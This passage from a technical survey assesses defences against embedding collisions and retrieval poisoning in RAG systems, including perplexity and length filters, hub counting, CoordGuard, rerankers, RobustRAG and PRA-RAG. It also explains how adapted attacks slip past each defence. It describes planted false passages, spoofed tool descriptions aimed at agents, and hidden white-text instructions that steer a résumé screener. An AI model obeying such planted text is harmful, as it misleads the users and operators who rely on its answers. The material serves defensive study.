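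The same distinction applies to ordinary accounts. If a company reset a password because a request sounded like the customer, anyone with the customer's old emails could try to get in by copying their style. The company could more safely use style as a warning. If an account's messages suddenly look different, it can ask the user to log in again, which takes an honest user only a moment.

Such alarms may become less useful as more people write with language models. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to decide whether a review came from a person or from one of their six models, and it was right about 87% of the time. The models evidently have recognisable styles, even when imitating someone. Two customers who use the same model might therefore sound like each other and unlike their own older messages.

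Zeng and Nini compare machine-written impersonations to audio deepfakes, which have made it harder for investigators to trust recordings. A recording can sound like someone whether the sound came from a person, a playback or a program.

Software agents also face this problem when they find tools or other agents through written descriptions. A stranger can publish a tool with the description of a bank's payment tool copied word for word, and the two descriptions will have identical embeddings. When an agent searches for the bank's tool, a match shows only that the description fits the request. Before sending any payment details, the agent has to verify who published the tool by checking its signature against a public key that the agent already knows belongs to the bank.

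## Which defences stop colliding texts?

Most published defences stop the crafted texts they were designed for, but many fail once the attacker adjusts the text. Meaningless triggers are the easiest to stop, because software can detect that they aren't ordinary language. A fluent passage that gives a false answer to the user's question is much harder to stop, because it is relevant to the question.

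Researchers have also worked more on attacks than on defences. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a review of RAG security, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put data poisoning attacks at 28.4% of the literature and general defence frameworks at 14.9%.

### Filtering out strange text

A perplexity filter deletes texts that a language model finds too improbable. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

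$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

where P is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested such a filter on E5, with ten GASLITE passages on one subject. They set the cutoff at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, so the filter deleted nothing genuine. It removed the ordinary GASLITE passages.

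They then adapted the attack in three ways. One version penalised high perplexity during the search, another chose only from the 1% of tokens with the highest probability under GPT-2, and a third shortened the trigger from about 100 tokens to ten. All three kept most of their success after filtering.

The short trigger works because perplexity is based on an average over the whole text. Suppose the attacker's message has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, and the trigger's tokens average −9. A 100-token trigger brings the overall average to −7.3 and the perplexity to about 1,460, while a ten-token trigger brings them to −4.2 and about 67. An operator could measure perplexity over short stretches of text instead, but this would probably flag more part numbers, tables and lists of names.

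The cutoff is also loose, because one very odd genuine passage can raise it. The adversarial decoding tests showed that a stricter cutoff rejects some genuine text.

A length filter deletes passages whose vectors are longer than any genuine passage's. It is useful only with encoders whose passages are ranked by dot product, where a long vector can make up for a low cosine with the query. Suppose a genuine passage's vector has length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query. A crafted passage with a vector of length 3 can match its score with a cosine of just 0.4, but if the filter limits length to 1.6, the crafted passage needs a cosine of at least 0.75.

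On Contriever-MS, ten GASLITE passages reached the top ten for 99.9% of unseen queries on a subject before the length filter removed them. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added a length penalty to the search, the new passages got past the filter but reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries. They expect that a better search could raise that figure. Even so, the filter cut the attack's reach by about nine-tenths without deleting a genuine passage, which makes it one of the better trade-offs among these defences.

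Filters can check queries as well as stored texts. Gupta and colleagues ran their meaningless strings through a gibberish detector, a small language model trained to recognise nonsense. It rejected every string, but also 1.0% of the real requests in two collections and 4.4% in a third, which consisted of image captions. All three collections contained harmful requests, so the detector's error rate on ordinary queries could differ. It seems likely to wrongly reject some queries that contain product codes, chemical names or foreign words.

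The strings were easy to detect because the search wasn't designed to make them resemble natural language. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether more natural strings could evade the detector and still retrieve the same results. The detector also can't be used on images.

Checking search results can catch some of what a check on the query misses. In another test, a safety filter had blocked 50 captions of sexual images, and the researchers replaced them with strings that the same filter allowed. An image search returned a sexual image first for 45 of the strings. When a second model described the retrieved images, the filter flagged 38 of the 50 descriptions.

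### Looking for hubs

The Black-Hole Attack, which inserts vectors at the centres of clusters, depends on hubs, so an operator can try to remove the conditions that create them. Li and colleagues tested three corrections on their own attack:

- ZN (Z-score normalisation) rescales each vector's entries to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- CL2 (centred L2 normalisation) is the mean subtraction described earlier.
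- noHub computes new vectors that are spread more evenly.

They also tested a filter that looks for the hubs themselves. It takes a small sample of stored vectors from every cluster, finds each one's nearest neighbours, and counts how often each vector in the database appears among them. It then deletes any vector whose count is more than twice the median, which is calculated only from vectors that appeared at least once. If the median is 3, the filter deletes any vector that appears seven or more times.

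For the Contriever encoder, the table shows the share of top-ten places that the inserted vectors filled. The last column shows recall, the share of expected items that the search still returned.

| Defence | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 54.9% | 52.9% | – |
| ZN | 83.1% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 86–90% |
| CL2 | 1.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 0.7% | 13.9% | 47.3% | 5–11% |
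| Counting filter | 7.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 95–96% |

ZN made the attack more successful on all three collections, and noHub made the search almost useless. CL2 stopped most of the attack but lost a quarter to two-fifths of the expected results. An attacker who knew about the correction could compute the cluster centres after applying it, which might restore some of the attack's success.

The counting filter did far better against an attacker who worked out the centres from the stored vectors, and with an approximate search it takes only seconds. When the attacker used public search queries instead, the inserted vectors still filled 91.9% of the places on HotpotQA after filtering, down from 93.4%. On Natural Questions the share fell from 81.5% to 68.1%, and on MS MARCO from 39.0% to 17.4%. The filter searches with stored passages, so it misses vectors that are close to queries but not to passages.

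The obvious fix is to search with real queries from the system's logs, which was not part of this test. This might also help against GASLITE, which also targets the centres of groups of queries.

Two filters from other researchers have similar weaknesses. SeCon-RAG flags vectors that are too close to a cluster's centre. On HotpotQA, it caught 98.3% of the inserted vectors when the attacker had used the stored vectors, but 13.5% when the attacker had used public queries. TrustRAG splits each query's top ten results into two clusters and discards the denser one. It caught 73.7% and 58.3% in the same two cases, but the attack filled so many of the ten places that only one to three genuine documents were left, alongside the inserted ones that TrustRAG had missed.

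### Suspicious agreement

An attacker who plants several texts for the same question gives the operator another clue, because those texts resemble each other. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027), a conference paper released in October 2026, describes a filter called CoordGuard that uses this clue. It examines the retrieved passages before the language model reads them.

For every pair of passages, CoordGuard multiplies their similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the question:

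$$W_{ij}=S_{ij}\,\min(s_i,s_j)$$

If two passages have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and cosines of 0.8 and 0.85 with the question, the result is 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). If one of them had a cosine of 0.4 with the question, the result would be 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4). The filter links pairs whose results are unusually high for that question, and passages connected by links form a group. The filter then scores each group for similarity, relevance and size, and removes the group with the highest score.

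The test planted three passages for each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. All three made the same false claim in different words. The language model received five passages per question, and these included at least one planted passage for 94.1% of questions and all three for 52.9%. A few texts in a huge collection can therefore make up most of what the model receives.

The table compares two ways of using CoordGuard with TrustRAG's clustering step. The last column counts only questions for which the search returned a planted passage.

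| Defence | Correct answers, no attack | Attacker's answer, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| TrustRAG's clustering | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| CoordGuard, only for unusually high scores | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| CoordGuard, always | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| No passages at all | 15.5% | 13.8% |

Without any passages, the model gave the attacker's answer 13.8% of the time (last row), presumably because the attack picks plausible mistakes. The 16.7% rate when CoordGuard always filtered is only slightly higher, so the filter removed nearly all of the attack's effect. But it also deleted passages for about 90% of honest questions and removed most of the benefit of searching.

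Genuine passages about the same fact also resemble each other, so the filter can't distinguish them from a coordinated attack. The resulting loss of accuracy varies with the questions, though. On HotpotQA, always filtering lowered the attack's success from 73.5% to 30.9% and reduced accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. Li, Guo and Xu also tried replacing the deleted passages with lower-ranked ones, which recovered many correct answers, but in that test the attacker had planted nothing further down the list.

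Attackers who adapted gained a modest advantage. When the researchers wrote planted passages that resembled each other less, the attack succeeded 29.0% of the time against constant filtering. When they chose candidate passages that lowered CoordGuard's score but still misled the model, it succeeded about 23% of the time. Giving each passage a different argument for the same false claim made no clear difference, because every passage still mentioned the subject of the question. The researchers did not test an attacker who optimised the text against the whole defended system.

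A single planted passage is harder to detect because there are no other planted passages alongside it. In a controlled comparison with constant filtering, one planted passage succeeded 21.3% of the time, two succeeded 6.7% and three 8.1%.

These planted passages were false answers to the question, so most of them weren't strictly collisions. Texts crafted to match one vector should be at least as easy to group if the filter uses the encoder they were made for, because two texts that each have a cosine of 0.97 with the same query must have a cosine of at least 0.88 with each other.

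### Keeping more than one vector

Every method so far leaves the search itself unchanged. An operator can also replace the comparison that a collision exploits. ColBERTv2 does this by keeping a vector for every token, a design called late interaction. If the query's token vectors are qᵢ and the passage's are pⱼ, the score is

$$s(q,p)=\sum_i\max_j\; q_i\cdot p_j$$

Each query token finds its best match in the passage, and the system adds up those matches.

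Late interaction prevents errors from cancelling out, which is what makes crafted triggers so effective. In the earlier toy example, the average of the token vectors (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) had a cosine of 0.99 with the target (1, 0). Under late interaction, a query token at (1, 0) would be scored against only the closer of the two vectors, giving a cosine of 0.8.

The design's main drawback is storage, because a 100-token passage needs 100 vectors instead of one. It is also vulnerable to an attacker who pastes the query into a passage, because every query token then has a good match.

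### Reading both texts together

A reranker goes further because it processes the query and the passage together, so the passage has no fixed vector that an attacker could aim at the query. With dot-product scoring, two texts with nearly the same vector must get similar scores. A reranker doesn't have this limit, so even texts with identical embeddings can get completely different scores.

Attacking many queries at once also takes more computation against a reranker. The attacker can't aim at the queries' average vector, because that shortcut relies on the dot product, and has to score the text with each query separately.

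Gupta and colleagues tested both designs with their meaningless strings. They built new strings for ColBERTv2 but reused the ones made for BGE-base to test the reranker, which reordered the top 100 results. In the table, "correct" is the share of real queries with a correct first result, and "kept" is the share of strings that returned the same first result as the real query.

| Benchmark | BGE-base: correct | BGE-base: kept | ColBERTv2: correct | ColBERTv2: kept | With reranker: correct | With reranker: kept |
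|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (intents) | 93.6% | 89.1% | 61.8% | 23.0% | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| BFCL (tools) | 65.0% | 70.5% | 66.2% | 18.2% | 55.4% | 2.4% |
| SciFact (science) | 60.0% | 53.0% | 54.3% | 11.3% | 59.3% | 2.7% |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 48.3% | 30.3% | 47.1% | 18.9% | 44.3% | 2.5% |

Both designs made the strings much less useful, and the reranker nearly eliminated them. But the reranker also gave honest users worse first results on all four benchmarks, especially CLINC150, where the system matches a request to a short list of intents. This reranker probably learned from questions and passages, which intents don't resemble. A second pairing, of the encoder BGE-M3 with a newer reranker, did better on SciFact, where correct first results rose from 51.0% to 61.7% and strings kept 0.7% of their original first places. On CLINC150 it still cut correct first results from 92.6%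 to 71.0%, and strings kept 14.0%. An operator should therefore test a reranker on the system's own queries before relying on it.

The near-zero figures are for strings that nobody had optimised against the reranker, so they don't show that rerankers are secure. A reranker is also a neural network, and an attacker can search for texts it scores highly, as the attacks on RAG described earlier did.

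False passages that look honest take less effort to get past a defence. When Li, Guo and Xu ranked 50 candidate passages with a reranker-style model instead of Contriever, their planted passages still misled the language model 47.0% of the time, down from 55.8%.

A reranker can't recover a passage that never reached it, so reordering the shortlist doesn't help if crafted texts fill it. Li and colleagues added their Black-Hole vectors to a question-answering system called LongRAG, which then reranked the results. The attack's success rate stayed above 80% even with the longest shortlist they tried. The attack lowered LongRAG's answer-quality score from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA, and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts.

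### Adding keyword search or a second encoder

Mu and colleagues call the combination of vector and keyword search the mainstream approach in RAG. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common way to merge the two rankings, gives each text 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. A meaningless text that ranks first by embedding but contains none of the query's words would get 1/61, or 0.016 points. A genuine passage that ranks fifth by embedding and third by keywords would get 1/65 + 1/63, or 0.031 points, and rank higher.

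An attacker can respond by including the query's words in the crafted text. If that text ranked first in both lists, it would get 0.033 points and beat the genuine passage. Keyword search did little to stop the on-topic texts in *SilentRetrieval* and *Confundo*.

Adding keyword search makes results worse for honest users when the best passage is worded differently from their question. That passage, like the meaningless text, scores well only in the embedding list, so the two rank similarly when the lists are merged.

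Adding a second, independently trained encoder might work better, because it can still match paraphrases. The meaningless strings that Gupta and colleagues made for one encoder mostly failed on others, so a text that scores highly under one and poorly under the other would be suspicious. The operator would have to store two vectors for every text. An attacker who knew both encoders could optimise a text for both at once, and *Confundo*'s results suggest that this can work, at least for texts on the query's subject.

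### Training a sturdier encoder

Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest training encoders to spread their vectors more evenly, since E5, whose vectors are crowded together, was easier to attack than MiniLM. They did not test such training. It may make broad attacks harder, but it wouldn't protect a known query, because a passage aimed at a single known query always ranked first even under MiniLM.

Another approach is to train the encoder to treat crafted texts as mismatches. The closest evidence is mixed. Similar training may have helped the recommender AMR resist rewritten descriptions, but an encoder that learned to reject rearranged sentences this way became worse at other retrieval. Training also covers only the examples the trainers thought of, so a fair test would have to run a new attack on the finished encoder.

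### Answering from one passage at a time

Even if some crafted texts always get through, the system can limit the damage each one does. RobustRAG, a method from 2024, has the language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of the separate answers.

Simple voting shows why this can come with a guarantee. Suppose someone asks when *The Magic Flute* premiered, and the search returns eight passages, of which six lead to the answer 1791 and two to 1790. If an attacker replaces one of the six, the vote is at worst five to three, and the answer stays the same. If the attacker replaces two, the vote can tie at four to four. Each replaced passage can move one vote from the right answer to a wrong one, which cuts the lead by two, so the right answer is safe only if its lead is more than twice the number of planted passages.

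The guarantee therefore applies to the passages the search returns, not the whole collection, and crafted texts are likely to be among those passages. In tests by Li, Guo and Xu, an attack on RobustRAG succeeded 22.8% of the time when one of the five passages was false, 51.9% when two were and 59.1% when three were. These results don't contradict the guarantee, because when passages are noisy, the right answer often has no lead over other answers even before an attack.

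The effect on honest users varied a lot. In the same tests, RobustRAG lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6% when there was no attack. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that RobustRAG raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 61% to 67% with the language model Mistral-7B, but lowered it from 67% to 48% with Vicuna-7B. RobustRAG was also slow, taking about 27 seconds per question, because the model has to run many times.

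### What PRA-RAG guarantees

Tan and colleagues try to get a guarantee without so many runs. Their method, PRA-RAG, combines the passages' embeddings instead of the answers:

1. Retrieve eight passages and list every possible set of three, which gives 56 sets.
2. Place the three embeddings in each set end to end to make one long vector.
3. Find the set whose vector is closest to the majority, meaning that the smallest possible angle around it takes in more than half of all the sets.
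4. Average the three embeddings in that set, giving more weight to passages that resemble the question, and pass the result to the language model.

The method needs most sets to be free of planted text. If the search returns K passages, ε of them planted, and each set has n passages, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

With one planted text among eight passages, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, so the condition holds. With two, only 20 are clean, so it fails. The main tests used one planted text, which is 20% of eight rounded down.

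The guarantee limits how far planted texts can move the chosen vector. Let z be the choice without an attack and z′ the choice with one. Let R be an angle wide enough that, whatever the attacker plants, more than half of the sets are still within R of z. By the way the method chooses z′, more than half are also within R of z′. Two majorities must overlap, so at least one set, w, is in both. The angle from z to z′ can't exceed the angle from z to w plus the angle from w to z′:

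$$d(z,z')\le d(z,w)+d(w,z')\le 2R$$

The program finds the best set only approximately, so the limit that Tan and colleagues use in practice is 3R.

The proof limits how far the combined vector can shift, but it doesn't rule out a small shift changing a date in the answer. The limits are also loose. Across the attacks tested with one planted passage in eight, they averaged between 0.84 and 2.34 radians (48 to 134 degrees), depending on the model and dataset. With Vicuna-7B they were always above 90 degrees, so the guarantee allowed the combined vector to end up with no similarity to the original.

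The paper is inconsistent about what else it assumes. According to the main text, clean and planted passages needn't be far apart. But an appendix assumes that most clean sets lie close together and that every set with a planted passage lies outside them. According to the appendix, no method of this kind can guarantee a clean choice otherwise. Embedding collisions are designed to violate that assumption, but they may not do so here, because PRA-RAG takes its embeddings from a language model rather than the search encoder, so an attacker would have to produce a collision in both.

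The measured results are much better than the guarantee. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, one planted passage produced the attacker's answer 46% of the time without a defence, 9% with RobustRAG and 1% with PRA-RAG. PRA-RAG's accuracy was 62% under attack, about the same as without an attack, and each question took about six seconds. On HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared 3% of the time, but accuracy fell from 49% to 37%.

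In another test, four of the 20 passages returned by the search came from the attacker, and the attack still succeeded at most 3% of the time. The guarantee did not apply here, because with sets of three, only 560 of the 1,140 sets were clean, slightly less than half. None of these attacks tried to defeat PRA-RAG in particular. A more demanding test would be an attack that tries to make a planted passage resemble the clean ones under the language model's embeddings.

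### Controls that don't depend on similarity

An attacker can craft a text to get almost any vector, but its wording doesn't affect who uploaded it. Controls based on the uploader therefore work equally well against nonsense, fluent lies and vectors inserted directly into a database.

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025), part of a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, recommends that operators enforce permissions inside the vector database, accept data only from verified sources, review and label data when they combine collections, and keep search logs that nobody can alter. The entry covers data poisoning and the recovery of texts from their embeddings but doesn't mention collisions.

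OWASP's example of poisoning is a job application with instructions in white text on a white background. An automated screening system reads the hidden text and recommends the candidate. OWASP advises extracting text with tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content. The same step could remove the invisible characters used against programming assistants.

The most effective control is to restrict who can write to the index. If only trained staff can add documents to a company's manual, an outsider can't insert a crafted text. But many systems exist to search what outsiders write. A mailbox that accepted email only from approved senders would be safer but much less useful. In such systems, an operator could instead keep outsiders' texts in a separate index and let an agent quote them but not act on them.

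Recording which account submitted each text helps when the operator can't keep strangers out. The system can then limit each account to one of the five passages that the language model reads, so a single attacker would need several accounts to supply a majority. When someone discovers a crafted text, the operator can also find and delete everything else from the same account.

The system has to record each text's source itself when the text arrives, because a source named inside the text can be faked. Li and colleagues cite work in which attackers attached invented but plausible sources to malicious texts. Even a correct record shows only where a text came from, not whether it is reliable, since a trusted employee can be wrong and an intruder can use the employee's account.

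When several customers share a database, checking permissions before ranking stops one customer's texts from affecting another's search results. Suppose a search instead ranks everything, takes the top ten and then removes texts the user has no permission to read. If another customer has planted eight crafted texts that reach the top ten, the user gets only two results. The user never sees the planted texts, but they have displaced genuine ones. Checking permissions first can make approximate searches slower, but the protection doesn't depend on the encoder.

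Logs make other defences better, but they don't stop an attack themselves. They contain the real queries that the counting filter needs, and they show an investigator which text the system retrieved before a bad answer. Because they record what users asked, the operator has to protect them too.

The table lists the main defences, what each has stopped or should stop, and how it can fail.

| Defence | Attack it stops | Known failure |
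|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Long nonsensical triggers | Fluent or ten-token triggers |
| Vector-length filter | Very long vectors under dot-product ranking | No use with cosine; an adapted attack still reached 9.6% of queries |
| Gibberish detector | Meaningless query strings | Doesn't apply to images; rejects some real queries |
| Subtracting the mean (CL2) | Most vectors inserted at cluster centres | Loses 23–41% of expected results |
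| Counting how often each vector appears | Vectors placed at the centres of stored texts | Vectors placed at the centres of queries |
| CoordGuard | Several planted passages that agree | A lone passage; removes genuine passages that agree |
| Late interaction | Most strings that match a single vector | Pasting in the query should still work |
| Reranker | Nonsense and irrelevant text | Texts optimised for the reranker; believable false answers |
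| Vector and keyword search | Texts without the query's words | Texts that include them |
| RobustRAG | One false passage among several good ones | Two or more false passages among five |
| PRA-RAG | One planted passage in eight | The guarantee doesn't cover the answer, or two planted passages in eight |
| Write controls and permission checks | Texts from people without access | Open collections, stolen accounts and honest mistakes |
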